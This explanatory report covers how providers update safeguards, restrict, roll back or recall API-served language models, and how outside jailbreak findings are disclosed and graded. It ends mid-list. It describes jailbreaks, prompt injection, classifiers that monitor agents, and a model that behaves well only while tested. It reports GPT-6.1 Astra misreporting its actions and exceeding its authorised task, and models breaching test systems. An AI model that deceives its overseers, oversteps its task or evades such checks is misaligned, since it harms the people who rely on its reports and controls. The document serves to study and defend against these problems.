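# Updating safeguards, restricting access and recalling language models after release

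## What a provider can change after release

A large language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells a model through an API (an application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another), the customer never receives the weights. The customer sends text over the internet to servers that the company or one of its cloud partners controls, and the servers run the model and return an answer. The provider of a model sold this way, called an API-served model, can keep changing the product long after launch. It can tighten its safeguards (the measures that prevent or detect harmful use), turn some users away, bring back an older version or switch the model off.

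Providers need these powers because testing before launch misses some problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives several reasons. The tools for assessing risk are immature, and a general model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some hazards arise only in real use, when the model interacts with other systems and with people who have bad intentions. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Some harms take time to develop. A model can also gain abilities after release that no earlier test could have covered, as outsiders work out how to give it tools or have it work in long chains of steps.

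A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can still produce regular failures in a popular service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives a success rate of 99.79% for the model's defence against one kind of attack, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the model has other safeguards around it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment results that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

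### The path of one request

When a programmer sends a question to a model through an API, the service typically checks the account first, though the order of checks varies between services. It looks up who is asking, which models and tools the account may use, and how many requests it may make an hour. The provider can change any of these permissions by editing a record, and the change can take effect with the next request. It can also treat accounts differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of risky help with cyberattacks for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. These controls are weaker when the provider can't easily identify the user. Many people reach a model through a downstream developer, a business that builds its own product on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider has more trouble identifying these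 users than its own paying customers.

The text of the request then goes to an input classifier. This is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. It usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. Changing that threshold is quick because it needs no training, but it also changes the number of false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Teaching the classifier to catch something new takes longer, because somebody must collect examples, retrain it and test the result. The provider can also decide what happens after a block. The service may refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback.

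The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that precedes the user's words. Anyone with authority over it can rewrite it in minutes, but its value as an emergency measure is limited. The provider writes the system prompt in its own chat app, but the downstream developer normally writes it when using the model over an API. The instructions also help only if the model follows them when a user pushes the other way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions in OpenAI's own tests, which is impressive but weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

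The provider has less freedom to change how the model itself answers, because the model's knowledge and learned refusals are stored in its weights. In the classification used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, limiting a model's capabilities means altering its weights or training, and teaching it to refuse means further training, while detection and access control operate around the model and leave it unchanged. Training can make a model refuse far more often. In its own tests with cyber jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But training takes time and produces a new version that needs testing again, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capabilities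 in place.

OpenAI can make Astra stricter for a particular account without changing the model's weights. It trained Astra in advance to refuse more when the service flags a user as potentially high risk. This approach only works for dangers that the provider foresaw during training.

An output classifier checks the answer before the customer sees it. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's safety document for an image generator, describes one monitor that examines all text and images going in and can stop the generation, and that also examines the finished picture and can withhold it. For agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, a check at the end would come too late, since an action taken partway through may already have done the damage. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions while it works. If they pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's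 coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action. Over the API, the task stops. Like the input classifier, these monitors are separate from the model's weights, so OpenAI can recalibrate them while the model stays in service.

Finally, the service may keep a record of activity for automated tools or human reviewers to examine later. OpenAI calls this layer offline detection and threat disruption. It is the slowest of the checks, but the only one that can examine weeks of activity together. This matters because a patient attacker can spread a project over many innocent-looking requests. It cannot retract an answer that the user has already received. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and shared it with others. Closing the account no longer contains that incident, although wider restrictions may still prevent the next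 one.

### Snapshots, aliases and resellers

A request also names the model the customer wants, and that name determines which changes reach the customer. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can request by name. An alias is a name that points to the newest snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* shows how easily people confuse the two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dated name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Anthropic dropped the date from the 4.6 generation onwards, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias. Anthropic does not change the weights behind a snapshot's name, and it gives an improved version a new name.

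Developers like snapshots because they want their products to keep working as before. Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights fixed but reserves the right to change what surrounds them, including the safety classifiers, the router that directs requests and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's candidates). If a snapshot starts behaving differently, such a change is the most likely cause. A provider can therefore quickly strengthen the safeguards around a snapshot without breaking its promise.

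When a provider repairs a model by changing its weights, it releases the new weights under a new model name. Customers who request the old name keep getting the old weights until they switch or the provider withdraws the old model. This is a good reason to expect providers to make urgent repairs to the classifiers first and to the weights later, if at all.

Withdrawing a model is more complicated when other cloud companies also sell it. Anthropic's models are available through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, some under different names. *模型弃用*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's page on retiring models, gives dates only for the platforms Anthropic operates, which are its own API, the Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own timetables, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another. This is a nuisance in a planned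 retirement, but in an emergency it means someone has to act on the other platform too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that providers require any partner holding the weights to carry out the provider's decisions. They also recommend that providers and cloud companies agree on a plan beforehand, including who may decide what.

None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. Each copy runs on its owner's machine, with no account checks or classifiers except those the owner chooses to install. The developer can stop distributing the file and publish a better one, but it cannot alter or recall copies already made. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme for this reason, and they note that the developer of a closed model likewise loses control of any copy of the weights that is stolen. Cloud companies still have some influence in these cases,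 because large-scale use of a big model requires a data centre, whose owner can refuse to host it. That may stop a popular public service, but it will do little to stop a small group with its own hardware.

### Naming the actions

Press reports use "pulled", "paused", "shelved" and "recalled" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter to anyone who depends on a model. Six terms are enough to distinguish the actions a provider can take.

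| Action | What the provider does | What customers are left with |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard update | Changes the measures that prevent or detect harmful use | The same model, with a different set of requests blocked |
| Access restriction | Limits which users, places, functions or volumes of use the model serves | The model, less some users or some uses |
| Rollback | Replaces the version in service with an earlier one | An older version |
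| Recall | Takes a released model out of service for everyone because of a fault or a feared harm | Other models, if there are any |
| Suspension | Carries out a recall that is temporary | Other models, and a prospect of the model's return |
| Retirement | Ends a model's service on a planned date, for reasons of cost or succession | Notice, and time to move |

Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 experienced a suspension in June 2026. Legal definitions of recall do not always match the one used here.

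OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, so this was not a recall, which takes a model away from people who already have it. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The already released GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

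A model that stays online but refuses a whole subject is under an access restriction, not a recall. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for general release but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI imposed this restriction at launch, but a provider could impose the same one on a model already in use.

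It is harder to say where a safeguard update ends and a restriction begins, since a provider may use the same classifier for both. The sensible test is whether the classifier blocks a request for its danger or for its subject. Improving a classifier's ability to separate dangerous chemistry questions from ordinary ones is a safeguard update. If the provider sets it to block all chemistry, customers lose a function, and calling the change a filter update would be misleading. Some changes fall between the two, because providers commonly block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin can grow until it covers most of a subject, and no exact width marks the point at which it becomes a restriction.

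Exceptions for favoured customers raise a similar difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a provider that discovers its model can help to design biological weapons. It keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation. Most customers would experience this as a rollback, and some newspapers would report it as a recall. Under the definitions above, it is an access restriction combined with a rollback, because some customers can still use the newer model. The distinction matters because a provider that keeps a model running for a few customers must also keep monitoring it and guard against attackers who break into those customers' accounts.

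Retirement and recall can have the same effect on a customer's software, which gets an error message in either case. They differ in the reason for withdrawing the model and the notice given. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and explains that the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Claude Haiku 3 got exactly 60 days, from 19 February to 20 April 2026. Retirement need not be permanent, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again. A provider could also rush a model into retirement because of a problem it doesn't disclose. That would in effect be a recall, but outsiders might have no way to tell.

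### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues also drew up a list of what a provider can do to a model already in use, and they took much of it from an earlier list of safety controls, in an appendix that Shevlane and colleagues had published in 2023. They call the measures deployment corrections and arrange them in five groups:

1. Restrictions on users: blocking particular people or groups, or admitting only those on an approved list.
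2. Limits on frequency: capping the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features: shortening the text that the model can handle at once, filtering its outputs, withdrawing customers' right to train it further, limiting its autonomy, or training dangerous abilities out of it.
4. Restrictions on use: forbidding high-stakes applications, offering a narrower version, or cutting the model off from tools.
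5. Shutdown: removing the model from the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or forbidding its return until an independent review approves.

Most of the list consists of access restrictions. The third group includes safeguard updates, such as filtering and retraining, alongside cruder measures. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the usual kind of training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Rollback has no entry of its own, but appears as something to offer customers during a shutdown, with a warning that the earlier version may have the same fault. The list shows the range of possible measures better than it shows the differences between them, but its main practical point still holds. Providers can combine the measures, so when a fault appears they rarely have to choose between doing nothing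 and switching everything off.

O'Brien and colleagues set out a four-stage procedure for using these measures, adapted from the handling of computer security incidents. In *preparation*, the provider decides which harms it is concerned about, what evidence would trigger a response, who may order one at any hour, and what customers in sensitive fields will use if the model is unavailable. It also writes its right to intervene into its contracts. *Monitoring and analysis* means watching the service, retesting the model at intervals, taking in reports from outsiders and the press, and separating real incidents from false alarms. *Execution* consists of containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading and may be as simple as closing an account, whereas remediation repairs the underlying fault and may require changes to the model and extensive testing. *Recovery and follow-up*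 covers the decision to restore service, notices and possibly refunds to customers, and an inquiry into why earlier checks missed the fault. For a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for its return, preferably with outside auditors involved, and they accept that some models should not return at all.

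## How outside findings reach the provider

The procedure O'Brien and colleagues set out relies partly on reports from outsiders. Before the provider can act on these, someone outside the company has to find a fault, recognise that it matters and have somewhere to report it.

### What outsiders can see

External testers, whether individuals or organisations, often have no more access to a model than a paying customer. They can send requests, read the answers and count how often a jailbreak works. They can prove this way that a jailbreak exists, but they can rarely explain it, because a refusal may look much the same whether the model or a classifier produced it. They also can't see the provider's records, so they don't know whether the monitoring team noticed the attempt or whether other people are using the same technique. If the jailbreak later stops working, they can only guess why.

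Working safeguards also make it hard for an outsider to judge what a model could do without them. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations in several stages, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, a tier for vetted security staff, 4 attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. Under Red Team Access, a tier for organisations that carry out authorised simulated attacks, the safeguards blocked none and 34 attempts succeeded. Individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify for Defense Access but currently cannot get Red Team Access. A researcher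 working alone could therefore confirm that the safeguards work without learning that the model succeeds in about two-thirds of attempts when nothing is blocked.

Participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they report, start with better information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives them free access to the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers running. They also receive the set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer, though they still cannot inspect the classifiers.

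Government institutes may get a model before customers do. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that are materially more capable. Early access gives the provider time to fix a fault before launch.

Providers also hire testing companies, which can notice problems that several of their clients share. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as one issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. These were failures of test environments, not jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would raise the same timing problem.

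A business customer sees how the model behaves in real work and usually has a contact at the provider, but customers can misjudge what they find. Anthropic's later tests found that many less capable models could also identify the software vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on Fable 5. Rival developers can buy access and have the expertise to interpret the results. Journalists depend mostly on what researchers and insiders tell them, though they can connect announcements that companies made separately. Ordinary users see the widest variety of real use, but often can report what they see only through a feedback button.

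### Where a jailbreak report can go

Many software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. AI companies run similar programmes but commonly exclude jailbreaks. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has found jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

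Anthropic's terms vary with the type of harm. For biological threats, it runs a closed bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this programme and OpenAI's equivalent as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions mention only biology.

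The arrangement for cyberattacks is nearly the reverse. When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports.

OpenAI's channel for biology resembles Anthropic's closed one. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants still sign an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), published in April, requires all prompts, completions, findings and communications to be kept confidential.

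In March, OpenAI opened a separate public programme that pays for reports of other safety faults, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are generally out of scope, but OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who may report | Reward | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
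| Anthropic, closed bounty | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal, on biological threats | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |
| Anthropic, HackerOne cyber programme | Cyber, in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, private bounty | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | NDA |
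| SecurityWeek on Google | None in the bounty; feedback inside the product | Any user | None for jailbreaks | No terms stated |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave on SpaceXAI | None in the bounty; a safety mailbox | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. SpaceXAI is the company formerly called xAI.

Most of the changes these companies announced between August and November 2026 concern ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a large increase in OpenAI's security rewards, with a new maximum more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google commits to publishing security reports that are submitted from 1 December onwards and earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Neither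 change relaxes the secrecy around biological jailbreaks. Anthropic was still inviting cyber reports on Fable 5 in late November.

### The case that disclosure is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. In their most striking example, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety mailbox in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and the lack of a personal reply doesn't prove that nobody read the email, but a reporter who hears nothing more cannot tell whether the danger remains.

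Their claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report is overstated in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers anyone a form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and the company's security bounty policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of every kind. These routes lack the assured reply and clear publication terms that the two authors most want. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs.

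Secrecy is a larger part of the complaint. An NDA can keep attackers from learning of a jailbreak before the provider has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose but object to agreements with no end date. They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. In its rules for software flaws, which are much less restrictive, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

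Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between biology and cyber to outside pressure. Anthropic needed to demonstrate a credible process for cyber findings after the suspension of Fable 5, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. Another possible reason is that publishing a software vulnerability helps defenders repair their systems, whereas publishing a method of extracting biological weapons advice helps few defenders other than the model companies, and the method might also work on a model whose provider has not fixed it. This is a good argument for keeping prompts and answers secret, but a weak one for hiding the number of jailbreaks or how long each repair took. Similarly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but that researchers be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period,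 and to notify governments and other affected companies at any time.

The companies also decide how serious a report is. Anthropic awards its biological bounties at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. A provider that grades a finding as minor pays less and can continue to advertise the strength of its safeguards, which creates a conflict of interest even if no one has exploited it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. They also support the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic and its partners had published shortly before.

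The argument about liability is more speculative. If a company records a danger, a plaintiff may later use the record to prove negligence, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that companies have an incentive not to acknowledge reports at all. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI later backed away from it. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that fear of lawsuits caused anyone to ignore a jailbreak report. Silence would also be a risky defence, because the researcher would still have a copy of the email.

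Bad terms can lead researchers to take their findings somewhere other than the provider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others may publish what they find, as one researcher did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Some users of the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one with relevant interests was reluctant to sign. These comments are weak evidence of how many capable testers stay away.

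### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google encourages users to report jailbreaks, but its bounty programme does not cover them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's argument that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants the programme to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a further reason, that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI similarly explained in its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, another host for such programmes, that safety problems in a model are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly.

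Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A provider may be able to train a classifier against one technique quickly and still have no general solution to jailbreaks. But a company can still act on a report about a particular technique when the general problem is hard, and it can accept reports without paying for them.

The two authors also tried Google's alternative, the feedback functions inside its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. A user who clicks thumbs-down gets no acknowledgement, and the legal complaint form includes a warning that Google may take no action. Both functions let the user complain about one answer but not explain a method that works across hundreds of questions.

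Google has a stronger practical argument in the number of reports it receives. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that the company temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty in October, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google's main bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Anyone can also generate thousands of jailbreak claims, and the reviewer may need a biologist to decide whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Anthropic (2025) kept an earlier bounty invitation-only so it could give participants timely feedback. Selecting participants is a reasonable response to limited staff, but it does not require those participants to stay silent permanently.

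### Safe harbour

A tester looking for jailbreaks has to ask for things that the provider forbids. The provider could respond by closing the account or, in principle, by going to court. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either if the tester follows certain rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researcher followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from termination. The technical protection matters at least as much for a model served through an API, because a researcher can't test it without an account.

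Their most important condition concerns who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to themselves. Anthropic still did so in the security policy it published in May 2026, which promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who do. That uncertainty gives a student who depends on one account more reason to hesitate than a large institute with lawyers.

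### A clearing house with a time limit

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and helped publish advisories once the fixes were in place.

The clearing house would take jailbreak reports from researchers whose identity it had checked. Staff would assess each report against a common rubric, and outside specialists would examine any output that appeared dangerous. Staff would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. This notice would be separate from any incident report that the law requires of a provider. The researcher would keep the jailbreak confidential for an agreed period, called an embargo,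 to give developers time to fix it and exchange data for training their classifiers. After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund supported by the developers. The clearing house would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

The proposal leaves the length of the embargo open. Embargoes in ordinary software are getting shorter. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts the time it gives other companies to fix flaws that its models find from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the change applies from January 2027, and that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will reduce its own 90 days to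 30 by January 2028. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The same could be true of jailbreaks, and a participant's silence would then protect the public less than it seems to. Even allowing for the difference in the harms, it is awkward for Anthropic to give other companies 30 days while its biological programme imposes silence with no time limit.

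Short embargoes are more practical for models served through an API, because a provider that improves a classifier can protect everyone whose requests pass through it, while a software company must wait for its users to install a patch. But the same jailbreak may also work on a downloadable model that nobody can patch centrally, so the clearing house would sometimes have to keep the details secret even after every provider had acted. It would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would like to steal. If the developers paid for it, outsiders would want to know whether those developers could influence its grades.

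In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early-stage project and acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to take part. FLARE-AI can deliver a report to the right place, but it cannot make a provider respond.

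### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Outsiders can also test several companies' models under identical conditions and publish the comparison. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this in July for four leading models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

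| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The two weak models came from companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, and the two strong ones from companies that pay for some jailbreaks. Four models are too few to show that bounties cause strong safeguards, and a company that takes misuse seriously would probably invest in both. But the developers of the weak models have less excuse, because FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

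The dollar figures measure the cost of searching for a jailbreak with one toolkit, not its market price. FAR.AI tested only a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. Its headline figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A model that does well in the test may therefore still be vulnerable. Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The results also go out of date quickly as safeguards change and new models appear.

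A public ranking informs customers and governments and may embarrass a company into acting, but an engineer fixing a particular weakness needs more detail.

### What a usable report contains

The provider's engineers must first be able to reproduce the fault. Anthropic pays nothing for a software report without enough detail to do this, and asks for the same level of detail in emailed jailbreak reports. Google asks for the model, the context and other metadata. For a model served through an API, a careful tester would also record the full model name, the platform, the account type and the time of each attempt. Without these details, an engineer may test the jailbreak against a newer classifier and wrongly conclude that it never worked.

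The report should give the number of attempts and the number that succeeded, because one alarming answer may be a fluke. For attacks that hijack a user's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur at least half the time. To support a claim that a jailbreak is universal, the report needs results from many different harmful requests, including those where the jailbreak failed.

Evidence of harm is harder to supply. A researcher can show that a model answered a forbidden question, but the provider also needs to know the capability gain, meaning what the answer lets an attacker do that other available tools do not. An easy way to check is to run the same request on other public models. An expert in the field may have to judge whether the answer is correct. The researcher should also say where the technique came from and who else knows about it, because the provider has less time to respond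 if it is already circulating on a forum.

Reviewers must read many weak submissions, so presentation matters. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher needs several to demonstrate the effect, and may close unverified reports written by AI. Help Net Security says OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports. A researcher with dangerous material should first send a redacted summary and ask for a secure way to deliver the rest, because many people who don't need to see the material may have access to an ordinary mailbox.

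## Judging how serious a finding is

A reported jailbreak may be anything from trivial to urgent, and the researcher who reports it often can't tell how serious it is. The provider judges this through triage, a series of checks that separates urgent findings from the rest.

### Triage

Engineers first try to reproduce the finding under the conditions the researcher recorded. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the finding, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kumari, in *Explained*, relays Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails once may work when someone repeats or modifies it. If a jailbreak fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

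They then measure how often the jailbreak works, both in a single attempt and across different harmful requests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. At that rate, an attacker who made a dozen independent attempts would have a better than even chance of success, so a low rate is reassuring only if the provider would notice the attacker before they made that many.

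Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, describe this as a fundamental unsolved problem, and find that existing methods often misread a model's answers and disagree with human judges. A crude automated grader may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is incoherent or wrong, so an expert in the field has to read the output. A penetration tester can check attack code by running it on an isolated machine, but a biologist reading a laboratory procedure usually has to rely on judgement.

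Next, engineers give the same task to other public models and to ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners. The comparison is fair only if the other models get the same number of attempts and the same help. For example, telling a weaker model which file contains a flaw makes it look better at finding flaws than it is. Engineers must also decide whether to jailbreak the other models or test them with their safeguards working, and this choice can completely change the result.

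Finally, the provider searches its logs for earlier uses of the technique. If it finds a match, it has an incident to investigate, a user to identify and perhaps a victim to warn. Finding no match is less conclusive, because another user may have worded the attack differently or reached the model through a platform whose records the provider can't search. A provider that already suspects serious harm should start this search without waiting for the other results.

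### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Even after these checks, one company could call a jailbreak "minor" while another calls it "serious". Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026 so that developers and governments could use the same terms. Quartz names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. The scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it has four axes.

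| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
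| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker must know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use, but that produces something new to professional hackers, has a high capability gain and a low ease of weaponization.

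The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones. Anthropic gives such a jailbreak a lower score because the model has not replaced that expertise.

The grader scores capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, scoring ends and the finding is rated CJS-0, also called "none" or "informational". Otherwise the grader adds the scores for all four axes and converts the total into a provisional level. The levels above CJS-0 are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so two CJS-2 findings do not amount to one CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's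 safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

Graders can then use their discretion to raise the level, but they can never lower it. Anthropic mentions three reasons for raising it:

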